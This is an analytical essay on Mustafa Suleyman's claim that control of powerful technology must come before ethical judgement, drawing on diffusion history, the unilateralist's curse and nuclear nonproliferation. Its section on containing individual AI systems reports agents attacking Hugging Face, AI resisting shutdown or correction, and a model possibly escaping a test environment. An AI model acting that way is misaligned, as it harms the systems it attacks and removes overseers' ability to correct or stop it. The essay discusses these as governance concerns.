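# Should controlling the spread of powerful technology come before judging its ethics, benefits and harms?

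## What the claim says and how it can be read

*The Coming Wave* (2023) is a book about artificial intelligence and synthetic biology by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft AI. The technology journalist Michael Bhaskar wrote it with him. Much of it concerns whether a society should first debate what a powerful invention is good for and whom it wrongs, or first secure the means to restrain it. Governments have faced the same choice over nuclear weapons, encryption software and research on dangerous viruses. Suleyman argues that restraint, which he calls containment, has to be in place. Without it, he writes in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), an excerpt from the book, "every discussion of its ethical shortcomings, or the benefits it could bring, is inconsequential."

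Suleyman (2023), in *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, defines containment as the "overarching ability to control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether they are still in development or already in use. This includes nonproliferation, which means keeping a technology from spreading to new holders, but only in "some circumstances". Elsewhere he describes containment as a set of technical, social and legal mechanisms, which is different from the ability those mechanisms are meant to provide. He seems to mean the ability, because he expects regulation such as the EU's AI Act to leave gaps and fall short of containment, however many mechanisms it sets up.

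In the sentence we call the priority claim, Suleyman says that control of powerful technologies must come first, because without it ethical criticism and benefit-harm analysis (the systematic comparison of a technology's likely gains with its likely damage) have little effect. "Control" here means the ability to make a decision about a technology take effect, whoever has that ability. The claim's meaning depends heavily on the word "inconsequential", which can mean "unimportant" or "without consequences". Only the second meaning fits the rest of what Suleyman has written. He thinks critics of AI can be right about something important and still change nothing.

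The ten steps that close the book cover much more than stopping the spread of technology. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for safety engineering, audits to verify that safety measures work, and slower development, perhaps through export controls. He also wants critics to become makers and companies to combine profit with a higher purpose. Governments should go back to building technology themselves, set standards, keep expertise in-house and negotiate an equivalent of the nuclear treaties. Steps eight and nine are a culture of real commitment among the people who work on frontier technologies and a popular movement beyond them. The tenth is coherence, so that the other nine reinforce one another.

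Of these, only export controls and treaties bear directly on who gets a technology. The steps on critics, company purpose, professional culture and public movements are largely ethical work, which is supposed to be inconsequential until containment exists. So either the sentence is looser than it sounds, or Suleyman counts ethical work as part of containment. The evidence favours the second reading. But the more a definition of containment includes, the easier the claim is to defend and the less useful it is for deciding what to do.

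### The argument step by step

Suleyman never numbers his premises. Pieced together from the excerpts and later essays, the argument runs:

1. Powerful technologies spread by default: the number of people, firms and states that can make or use them keeps growing.
2. Once a technology has spread, ethical criticism and benefit-harm analysis change little about what happens with it.
3. Control is achievable to a useful degree.
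4. The costs of control are acceptable.
5. So control comes first.

Most of the evidence in Suleyman's *Containment for AI* (2024) is about how technology spreads. He calls it a "seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and widespread. Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's, in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented his automobile in 1885, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons only a "very partial and uneasy exception", citing the thousands of warheads still deployed, the states that want their own and the long record of accidents and near misses.

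Suleyman gives much weaker support for the premise about criticism, relying on stories about inventors. Thomas Edison wanted the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. Alfred Nobel meant his explosives for mines and railways. These cases show that an inventor's intentions don't bind the people who use the invention, but not that courts, legislators, campaigners or customers are equally helpless. Two of Suleyman's own examples suggest they aren't. Governments banned CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, long after refrigerators had become common around the world, though he attributes the ban partly to cheaper and safer substitutes. In the 2024 essay, he also says that growing public demand for green energy and environmentally friendly products has pushed companies and governments to act.

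A defender could reply that the CFC ban worked because governments could enforce it, so criticism mattered only where control was available. That is fair, but it changes the premise, which is now about criticism without control, whether or not the technology has spread. The new premise is nearly true by definition, since a decision that nobody can carry out has little effect. It is still an open question whether criticism can help create control where there was none. If it often can, it is wrong to call criticism inconsequential before that control exists.

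Suleyman's case that control is feasible rests more on the need for it than on a record of success. He wants containment to avert catastrophe "but not so invasively as to invite a dystopia", which implies that some controls would be too invasive, but he does not say which ones or estimate the harm they would do. A sceptic should therefore question the last two premises most closely. Someone could accept everything he writes about printing presses and still conclude that societies should learn to live with technologies they cannot contain.

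### Four meanings of "first"

Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is unclear until we define "first". The word could mean at least four things, so two people who agree with Suleyman's sentence may be agreeing with different claims.

The claim can mean that control is a logical precondition, so that a judgement has an effect only if there is control. A hospital ethics committee's ruling against a treatment, for example, has an effect only because somebody can withdraw the treatment. This reading does not imply that control must be established first, since the committee may deliberate for months before anyone touches the patient. His texts support this reading best. The phrase "without containment, inconsequential" has the form of a precondition, and the same reading appears in Issues in Science and Technology, where containment is the "necessary precondition" for managing the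 wave.

"Come before" can mean earlier in time, so that the controls are built first and the ethical debate follows. The 2024 essay gives this reading some support, since it ends by calling containment the "first critical step" and denying that it is the final answer to technology's problems. Yet in the same essay Suleyman says that containment "must combine cutting-edge engineering with ethical values", and that these values will inform government regulation. If values are to shape the rules, they have to be considered before the rules are finished. An export control officer, for example, needs to know which uses are bad enough to justify refusing a licence, which is an ethical question that involves weighing benefits and harms. The temporal reading therefore supports only the weaker advice to start on control early, before a technology is everywhere, and to judge the technology at the same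 time.

The claim may also be about effort, meaning that control deserves the larger share of money, talent and public attention. The texts partly support this reading. Suleyman writes that most people's attention "has correctly focused on the social and ethical implications" of AI, but he complains that the discussion often leaves out technology's tendency to spread everywhere. He is asking for a missing topic to be added, which is hardly asking ethicists to move to other work. In the book excerpt he goes further and says that little will be more important than fleshing out a vision of containment. That supports giving control more effort than it gets now, which is much easier to defend than giving it more than half.

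The last meaning is absolute priority, under which no other concern, including benefit, liberty and fairness, could justify having less control. The surrounding text rules this meaning out, although "inconsequential" can suggest it when read alone, as can a line in the 2024 essay that calls containment "the only answer". Suleyman describes regulation, technical safety and new forms of ownership and accountability as necessary but not sufficient for safer technology, and he lists guaranteed access to advanced systems among the measures he wants. The book excerpt calls for the safeguards of the democratic state to survive. Someone who gave control absolute priority would not limit it for the sake of access, democracy and the avoidance of dystopia.

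The best-supported version of the priority claim is the precondition reading, combined with a moderate call for more effort. It is much less startling than the sentence in the book.

### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

The first chapter of *The Coming Wave* is titled "Containment Is Not Possible", and the second-to-last is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". By an estimate in *Issues in Science and Technology*, three-quarters of the book argues that containment is not possible.

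"Not possible" is a forecast and "must be possible" expresses a need, so the titles contradict each other only if taken literally. The forecast is based on how technologies have spread in the past and on the incentives that now drive AI: profit, national pride, military advantage and the openness of research. Suleyman moves from forecast to need within two sentences, writing that containment is "not, on the face of it, possible" and then that "for all our sakes" it must be. Like a doctor who says that a patient must pull through, he is conveying how much is at stake, which doesn't make containment more likely.

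Suleyman's argument assumes both that technologies always spread and that the next one can be contained, and these premises are in tension. Every example that makes spread look inevitable is also an example of control failing, so evidence for the first premise weakens the case for the second. If control were impossible, the priority claim would imply that all ethical discussion of AI is permanently inconsequential, and the advice to put control first would be advice to begin with something nobody can do.

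He avoids contradicting himself by treating control as a matter of degree. He qualifies the "immutable" law of spread with "seemingly", and he calls uncontrolled proliferation a "default", which people can sometimes override. His nine questions about what makes a technology easier or harder to contain would be pointless if containment were never possible. In the lines that Issues in Science and Technology reproduces from the ten steps, he claims only that people can slow the wave for a while and in certain fields, and he calls the time gained "invaluable". On this reading, he denies in the opening chapter that anyone can seal a technology away for good, and in the closing chapters he asks for enough delay and restraint to be useful. This position is coherent, but he doesn't say how much control is enough for ethical discussion to start having consequences.

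### Jonas and Joy

The idea that humanity has lost control of its own tools, and needs to regain it before anything else will help, predates the current AI industry. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas developed it in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. Jonas distinguished three degrees of power. The first is humanity's power over nature. The second is the momentum that this power has since acquired, which now drives along the people who supposedly wield it. The third, which is still missing, is a power over that power, with which people could check the momentum before it ends in disaster. Jonas thought that private insight and conscience were too weak for this task and that the check had to come from society.

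This sounds much like containment, but Jonas started from ethics. He began with a duty to ensure that human beings continue to exist and live genuinely human lives. He added a rule for acting under uncertainty, which is to give bad forecasts more weight than good ones when they conflict. The need for power over power follows from these two principles. Control can therefore be a precondition for ethics to take effect, while ethics provides the reason for control.

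In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that these technologies would need mainly knowledge, unlike nuclear weapons, which had required rare materials and large, visible installations. Their products might also copy themselves, so a small group or even one person could cause destruction on a scale once possible only for states. The only realistic alternative he could see was to "limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, and proposed verification and a code of conduct for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

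Joy wanted some technologies never to exist, whereas Suleyman writes that containment seeks "not to stop the technology but keep it safe and controlled". Yet Joy's proposal requires a lot of judgment before any control is possible. To know what to relinquish, somebody must first compare benefits and harms and decide which technologies are "too dangerous", and too dangerous compared with what.

### From containing a technology to containing an AI system

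Since late 2025 Suleyman has also used "containment" to mean keeping a particular AI system from escaping its operators' control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay for Microsoft AI, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone could "contain (secure and control)" a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, "let alone align" it, by which he means make it care enough about humans not to harm them. He proposes instead "humanist superintelligence", very capable systems kept to particular fields such as medicine, with limits on their autonomy. He asks for containment and alignment together, continuously, and ranks neither above the other.

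On 7 January 2026, Suleyman put containment before alignment in a post on X. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote, adding that talk of alignment was putting the cart before the horse (quoted in NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO*, 2026). In the post, containment means the ability to set boundaries on an AI system, restrict its agency and enforce the constraints. Alignment means getting the system to reflect human values and act in humanity's interest, which he says amounts to "asking nicely" without enforceable limits. As in his 2023 sentence, he puts control first, but here he treats alignment, rather than ethical discussion, as futile without it.

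The order of containment before alignment is less certain than the slogan suggests. An operator can enforce limits on a weak system whatever its aims. But limits on a system more capable than its operators may hold only as long as it does not try to get round them, and in that case containment requires some alignment first. Suleyman's own work later in the year also suggests this. On 14 September Microsoft published a draft code of conduct, which Daws (2026), in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, describes as open for consultation. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that under the draft Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that humans can understand, and must regard any breach of the code as a failure. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use the code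 to train its models after six weeks of public comment. Training a model not to resist shutdown shapes its dispositions, so by the January definitions Microsoft would be using alignment to achieve containment.

His other remarks that month also mix the two. In an interview reported in TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman*, he explained containment as reducing a system's autonomy, deciding which tools it may use and keeping it inside its intended environment, all of which are external limits. But he also objected to the document that the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, because it leaves open whether Claude has moral status. He told CNBC, in remarks carried by Financial Express, that a system that believes it has rights would be "much, much harder" to turn off or control. According to TecnoAndroid, he presents this as a hypothesis for experiments to test. If it is right,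 what a model has learned to value affects whether anyone can contain it, so alignment can't simply come second.

An attack in July prompted all this, when a swarm of roughly 700 OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman called it "a warning shot". He concluded, as he told Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for laboratories to coordinate by disclosing to responsible third parties how capable their models are.

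"If we can't align it, we should not build it," Suleyman told Ina Fried of Axios, as quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), and he added that in that case "we should stop entirely". The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) dates the interview to Monday, 30 November. The press reported this as a statement about models that companies cannot control, but his words were about alignment. In January he had placed alignment after containment, whereas here he made it a condition for building anything. The two statements are compatible if he requires both, with containment coming earlier, but the Axios interview does not restate the claim that containment comes first.

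The word "containment" therefore covers two claims. The 2023 claim is about the spread of a technology: how many people and states can make it or use it, and whether a society can still limit or withdraw it. Governments, treaty partners, companies and publics would do the containing. The January 2026 claim is about a single running system, which its operators contain with restricted permissions, isolated computers and an off switch. Each kind of containment can fail while the other holds. Suppose a company publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an "open-weight" model. Even if the model obeys every shutdown command, anyone with suitable hardware can run it and alter it for purposes its makers would oppose. Conversely, a laboratory could keep the only copy of a model and still have it break out of a test environment.

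Evidence about whether a company can contain its own technology has to be kept separate from evidence about whether states can stop a technology from spreading. The Hugging Face attack counts against one company's ability to contain its own agents, but it is almost no evidence about what states can do. Similarly, a ban on refrigerant gases or sixty years of nuclear treaties can't show whether a sandbox will contain an AI agent.

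The newer claim depends partly on the older one. "We should stop entirely" is a decision about a technology, so it has to bind more than the person who announces it. Microsoft can switch off its own data centres but not a competitor's, and other companies might not stop. International Business Times reports Suleyman's remark alongside the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that stopping or pausing AI is "infeasible".

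## Why technologies spread, and when objections fail to stop them

If a company stops work on a technology, its competitors may carry on. This possibility is central to Suleyman's argument because it would explain how a technology can spread while many of the people involved object to it. His examples of printing presses and engines show that some technologies have spread widely, but they don't explain why. The reasons matter because objectors can do a lot about some causes of spread and very little about others.

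### From demand to competition

Technologies spread because people want what they do, so a technology few people want is easier to stop. Most countries condemned and banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg thinks the ban has worked simply because demand is very low.

When a technology is in demand, its cost usually falls. Producers learn from making the early copies, lower prices bring in new buyers, and the larger market pays for bigger, more efficient workshops. Suleyman's figures for printing imply that the number of presses in Europe doubled about every five years for half a century. By his account, France and Italy each produced a few hundred thousand manuscripts per century in the Middle Ages, and around 400,000 books a year about a century after printing began. He gives no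 sources for these numbers, so they are best read as orders of magnitude, but they are consistent with his total of 500 million books for seventeenth-century Europe. That total comes to five million a year, or about a dozen countries printing 400,000 each. Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman Empire ever had a comprehensive ban on printing; a long ban would be an obvious counterexample to this pattern.

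The combustion engine spread much more slowly at first. Suleyman says it took over a hundred years to perfect, and that even in the 1870s only a few working examples existed, in German workshops. Carl Benz sold 69 cars in 1893, when the car would have looked like an expensive curiosity and given people no reason to campaign against traffic deaths or exhaust fumes. Sandberg connects this problem with the Collingridge dilemma, in which people could influence a technology most easily when it is new but rarely know enough about it then to try. People therefore tend to object after factories, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology.

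The next step is copying, and copiers often improve what they copy. Copying is easiest when the technology is pure information, as with encryption software, and hardest when it depends on skills that nobody has written down. In his essay *Technically Lost*, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas describes the F-1, the engine that powered NASA's Saturn V moon rocket. All the blueprints were still on file in 2013, yet engineers had to redesign almost the whole engine because the original team had worked by trial and error and used parts that nobody made any more. American weapons makers similarly forgot how to produce FOGBANK, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s.

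Whole societies have lost technologies too. Maas lists Polynesian communities that lost pottery, one of Suleyman's examples of a technology that always spreads. But Maas also finds that people usually recover or replace what they lose, sometimes only after centuries. Suleyman's "law" therefore doesn't hold in every time and place, but it describes the world as a whole over the long run much better.

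Competition is the last step, and the hardest on objectors. The owner of a haulage firm might refuse to buy driverless lorries because they would put her drivers out of work. While no rival uses them, her refusal costs her little. Once some rivals have them and cut their prices by a fifth, she loses customers until she buys the lorries or closes. Even if her argument is sound and persuades half the industry, the lorries will still spread if the other half can take over the market. Criticism can change what people want to do, but they may lose business if they act on it. A law that bound every haulier would remove that penalty, which is the best argument that criticism needs control behind it.

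### Ellul, Winner and Dafoe

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul took a much more sweeping view in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used the term "la technique" for the search for the most efficient method in every area of life. He thought that once people compare methods by efficiency, they no longer really choose, because the most efficient method wins and moral objections play no part. The American political theorist Langdon Winner made a related argument in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), that people adjust their goals to suit their tools. He called this "reverse adaptation". For example, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may come to value whatever those tests can measure.

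If Ellul is right, ethical criticism is close to useless, as Suleyman's argument requires. But Ellul's theory leaves just as little hope for controlling technology. The regulators, engineers and diplomats who would have to contain it also live in a society that picks the most efficient method, and Ellul gives no reason to think they could act otherwise. Defending the priority claim therefore requires a theory in which moral argument is weak but collective control is still possible.

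Later historians and sociologists of technology, known as social constructivists, rejected this view entirely. They studied how particular inventions developed and found competing interests and ideas, along with many dead ends. The bicycle, for example, could have turned out differently. If they are right, criticism is most likely to succeed early, while the design can still change. In an essay from about 25 years ago, Winner granted that constructivist methods were useful for reconstructing past choices, but he found them "distinctly impotent" for decisions that society faces now. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes the essay in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), published in Technology and Society.

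Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, trained at Cornell in one of the leading constructivist departments. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he recalled being told that technological determinism was a position nobody serious defended. He thought this left large patterns unexplained, such as Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In 2015 he proposed that constructivism and determinism can both be right at different scales. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years will see choices and accidents, while one who studies many societies over centuries will see convergence.

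Dafoe explains the convergence by selection, which he calls military–economic adaptationism. Most groups may ignore a new technology, but if one group uses it to gain an advantage, its rivals eventually have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. He borrows the old saying that technology merely opens a door, and adds that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

Unlike Ellul's theory, this one applies only when the technology gives its users a real advantage, at least one rival adopts it, and those who abstain have no protection from that rival. Helen Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology partly to avoid attack or coercion, and that the structure of the international system affects how fiercely they compete. The pressure on a government to adopt something its citizens object to may therefore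 be much stronger in one decade than in another. Rivals who fear each other can also change that pressure by agreeing on limits. This gives the priority claim a theoretical basis, because an enforceable agreement among competitors could still work even though moral argument is weak against competition.

Dafoe warns campaigners against assuming that history is the sum of everyone's efforts. Sometimes a social system cancels out attempts to change it. If some engineers refuse to build a weapon, the manufacturer may raise its salaries and hire others. He advises people to put their effort where it has a lasting effect. This advice would make little sense if all objections were equally futile.

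Believing that a technology is inevitable can also add to the pressure to build it. Zachary quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". His main example is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was possible and that Germany might be pursuing it. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which shows that a warning about a dangerous technology can become a reason to build it before somebody else does. Germany, as Zachary notes, never mounted a sustained effort.

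### The completion conjecture

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a still more general claim, the technological completion conjecture, which Sandberg quotes. Under this conjecture, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flight, not particular machines. Sandberg notes that civilisation has limited time and matter, so it will never build some machines, even fairly simple ones. He considers this objection uninteresting because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could achieve a capability if some person or small group in it wanted to.

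The conjecture sets no time limit. Sandberg's illustrations include Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which preceded working helicopters by centuries, and the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers largely completed in 1991. According to a footnote, the tolerances of Babbage's time would probably have been good enough to build it. If a delay of 170 years is compatible with the conjecture, so is a great deal of successful opposition. Postponing a dangerous weapon for a century would be an enormous achievement, even if someone eventually built it.

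Obtaining a capability also doesn't mean spreading it. The conjecture would hold even if one government kept a technology in a single guarded building. To conclude from "somebody will eventually do it" that objections change little, we need to know how many people can act and whether one of them acting alone is enough.

### When one actor is enough

In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Twenty laboratories, for example, might each be able to publish instructions for making a virus more transmissible. Even if all of them want to do good and none is reckless, they will make some honest mistakes in estimating whether publication would help or harm the world. If nineteen decide against publishing and one decides in favour, the instructions are out. The most optimistic laboratory therefore decides for everyone, and the more laboratories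 there are, the more likely it is that at least one has been far too optimistic about publishing.

A simple formula shows how the risk grows. Let each of n independent actors release the technology with probability p. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of twenty actors has a 5% chance of releasing a technology, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Control could lower this risk by halving the number of actors able to release the technology, and persuasion could lower it by halving the chance that each of them does. The table also shows what happens when one actor, a "holdout", is certain to release.

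| Situation | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| 20 actors at 5% each | 64% |
| 10 actors at 5% each (control halves the number) | 40% |
| 20 actors at 2.5% each (persuasion halves the probability) | 40% |
| 19 actors at 5% each and one holdout | 100% |
| 19 actors at 2.5% each and one holdout | 100% |
| 19 actors at 5% each, with the holdout blocked | 62% |
| 19 actors at 2.5% each, with the holdout blocked | 38% |

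When everyone is open to argument, persuasion and control have almost the same effect, because the risk of release depends mainly on the number of actors multiplied by each one's chance of releasing the technology, provided that chance is small. Ethical criticism therefore matters in this basic case. If one actor cannot be persuaded, persuading the others achieves nothing unless that holdout is also controlled. Blocking the holdout still leaves a 62% chance that one of the other nineteen will release the technology, and getting that below 40% requires persuasion as well.

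Persuasion is also less effective when many actors could release a technology. If a thousand actors each have a 5% chance of releasing it, release is practically certain, even if persuasion halves each actor's chance. To bring the overall risk down to 40%, critics would have to reduce each actor's chance to about one in 2,000. A larger group is also more likely to include someone who will not listen, which is Sandberg's explanation for why bans on cheap, easily hidden technologies tend to fail. Suleyman's position finds its best support in this part of the model, because as a technology spreads, more people can misuse it and critics have to be more and more persuasive to achieve the same result.

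The formula also assumes that the actors decide independently, but real actors often don't. Scientists read the same journals and belong to the same professional bodies. If the twenty laboratories decided jointly, with a 5% chance of favouring release, the overall chance of release would be 5% instead of 64%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could go ahead alone should give weight to the others' judgement and often hold back. This ethical norm works without an enforcer among people who accept it.

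Both methods become less effective over time. If the 5% is an annual chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the twenty will have released within two years, and that chance approaches certainty over time, roughly as the completion conjecture would predict. Halving each actor's annual chance would raise the expected wait from about a year and a half to two and a half years. Whether the extra year is useful depends on what people do with it.

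### Technologies that people left unbuilt

All of this assumes that technologies spread by default, but Maas has collected evidence against this. He reports that his survey includes about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, many of which still need further analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) presents a selection of these cases, sorted into two broad groups.

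One group of cases involves long delays. Sometimes nobody noticed an easy improvement. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. Other delays came from cultural preferences, government policy, bureaucratic rivalry, or earlier investments that drew money and attention elsewhere. In England, investors avoided the mechanised sawmill for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed it.

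The other group consists of technologies that people envisaged and then deliberately gave up. The physicist Edward Teller planned nuclear weapons with a yield of ten gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but they were never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", weapons meant to spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early counterpart of the internet. Most of the states that considered or started nuclear weapons programmes also gave them up.

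Maas argues that such cases are easy to miss because people remember new weapons and failed treaties, while machines that were never built leave little or no record. People may also assume in hindsight that a cancelled project could never have worked, and that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to build it. He suspects that there are more cases than we know of. Suleyman's evidence has the same bias in a stronger form. He generalises about "foundational" technologies, but people call a technology foundational only after it has spread, so his sample leaves out those that didn't.

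We still can't tell from the survey how common restraint is. Maas has no count of the tempting technologies that people did build, so the 160 cases refute the claim that such technologies always get built, but not the claim that they usually do. Many of the cases also have nothing to do with objections, as when a committee cancels a computer network because of infighting. Maas finds that genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure explains restraint in only "a few cases", and only these are evidence against the idea that criticism changes little.

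A sceptic could add that many of these technologies were unpromising anyway. Ten-gigaton bombs could do little of military use that smaller bombs couldn't. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as good an explanation. He accepts that the people in charge sometimes did think a technology unworkable, redundant or too expensive, but he argues that this doesn't explain every case and that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict.

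AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list compiled by a research group that studies the future of AI, offers a better answer to the sceptic. It covers technologies that people resisted despite large incentives, because of harms that would not soon fall on the people deciding. The group has investigated three:

- Geoengineering, or deliberate intervention in the climate, could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has inhibited the experiments that would have to come before it.
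- Nuclear power could have been worth $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year to some of the countries that turned against it. In these countries local opposition grew into national movements.
- Vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI Impacts blames the caution of research ethics boards.

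These estimates are rough, each spanning a factor of ten, but even the low ends seem promising. The third case also shows that restraint can be a mistake.

Dafoe's theory helps explain why objectors did so well here. A country that declines to cool the planet does not lose customers or territory to one that goes ahead, and may share the benefit. Germany could close its nuclear plants, at some cost, without exposing itself to conquest. In both cases the potential gains were very large, but abstaining did not give a rival a decisive advantage. The theory predicts that objections will be much less effective against a technology that helps its users win wars or markets.

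Defenders of default spread may reply that the older cases come from societies too different from ours to be relevant. In *No True Scotland*, Maas discusses a version of this reply from the economist Robert Heilbroner, who thought that capitalism exerts an "economic force field" that makes the path of technology more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome. Maas agrees that recent societies are the better guide, but he objects to excluding premodern ones altogether, since nobody has drawn a defensible line between the societies that count and those that don't. Suleyman would struggle to draw one, because his own law covers pickaxes, ploughs and pottery. Heilbroner's point is still a strong one for forecasts about AI, because sawmill investors in early modern England did not face competitors with global supply chains and billions in venture capital.

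Maas does not expect restraint to come easily for AI. In Verfassungsblog he identifies several features that seem to have helped past actors hold back on their own: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way, ownership by a single institution, or public dislike of the technology. In 2022 he judged these features absent or weaker in AI. AI companies can sell each generation of models while they work on the next, and several compete to do so, whereas a radiological weapon earned nothing during development. AI also lacks many of the features that have made coordinated weapons bans possible.

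He still wants restraint kept available as a backup, and he thinks lawyers should look beyond treaties for ways to achieve it. They could try to change how policymakers see AI, alter the interests of the institutions competing over it, or redirect investment in the hardware it depends on.

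## How well controls on spread have worked

Governments find it much easier to restrict objects than ideas. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several describe failed attempts at secrecy. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about nuclear fission, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later got past the Manhattan Project's security. Governments have done better at restricting uranium and plutonium, which is one reason people who want to slow AI focus so much on its hardware.

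Suleyman's argument holds only if controls can work well enough to be useful. A control doesn't have to last forever to be useful. It may stop some people from ever getting a technology and only delay others.

### How a control works

To control the spread of nuclear weapons, governments need a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input that every weapon requires. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because producing them takes large, expensive plants. Governments also have to detect transfers, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether the material at nuclear sites matches what each state has declared. If some is missing, other governments have to penalise the state with sanctions or force. States that comply expect something in return, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, gives them access to civilian nuclear technology.

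Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt the training of the largest AI models, and they compare this kind of control to income tax. The tax code sets what people owe, employers withhold the money from wages, and auditors check for cheating afterwards. People would ignore the code if nobody collected the tax, and would hide their income if nobody audited them. But taxpayers can't easily opt out, whereas a state can refuse to sign a treaty or leave it later, so the countries that want control have to make membership worthwhile.

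### Suleyman's nine questions

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how a technology might be contained. He argues that computers are harder to contain than nuclear weapons because they have a great many purposes rather than one. Because transistors, unlike fighter jets, have become far cheaper, many more people can pose a threat that needs only basic computing. Chemical weapons are easier to give up than AI because they have few advantages and many drawbacks. He also asks whether a technology helps attackers, as the V-2 missile did in the Second World War, or defenders, as radar did.

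He doesn't work through whole technologies, so the answers in this table are not his.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | Encryption software in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it general-purpose or specific? | Specific | One function, useful to almost everybody | General-purpose |
| Is it moving from atoms to bits? | No | It was already bits | The models are bits, the chips are atoms |
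| Are price and complexity falling? | Slowly | Quickly | Quickly |
| Are there safer alternatives? | Conventional weapons, a powerful ally | None as good | Narrower systems, for some uses |
| Can a small actor do great damage with it? | Yes | Not directly | Increasingly |
| Can it act without oversight? | No | No | Increasingly |
| Does it bring a large strategic advantage? | Yes | Some | Yes |
| Does it favour offence or defence? | Offence | Defence | Both |
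| Are there resource or engineering constraints? | Severe | Almost none | Severe for training, slight for copying |

Suleyman doesn't say how much weight each question should have, and the history suggests that they shouldn't count equally. Governments have contained nuclear weapons better than almost any other technology, even though these weapons favour attackers and bring an enormous strategic advantage, which should make them very hard to contain. Encryption spread widely, even though it is defensive and did little direct damage. Scarce inputs and ease of copying seem to be the best predictors of whether a technology will spread. The questions about small actors, autonomy and offence are more useful for judging how much harm it would do if it spread.

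Suleyman also uses the questions as advice to developers. He wants them to favour narrow systems over general ones and defence over offence, and he points out that people are less likely to lose control of a technology designed to need their intervention. The advice makes sense even if a technology does badly on most of the questions today, because some of the answers depend on what people choose to build.

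### Nuclear weapons

On 21 March 1963, President Kennedy told a news conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) recounts that when he returned to the subject, he spoke of a possible 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, only five countries have joined the original four: China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa also built the bomb but then gave it up.

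The record looks very good compared with Kennedy's numbers, but they aren't a reliable estimate of how many countries would have built the bomb without controls. He was describing a danger he wanted to avoid, and he may have overestimated how many governments wanted nuclear weapons.

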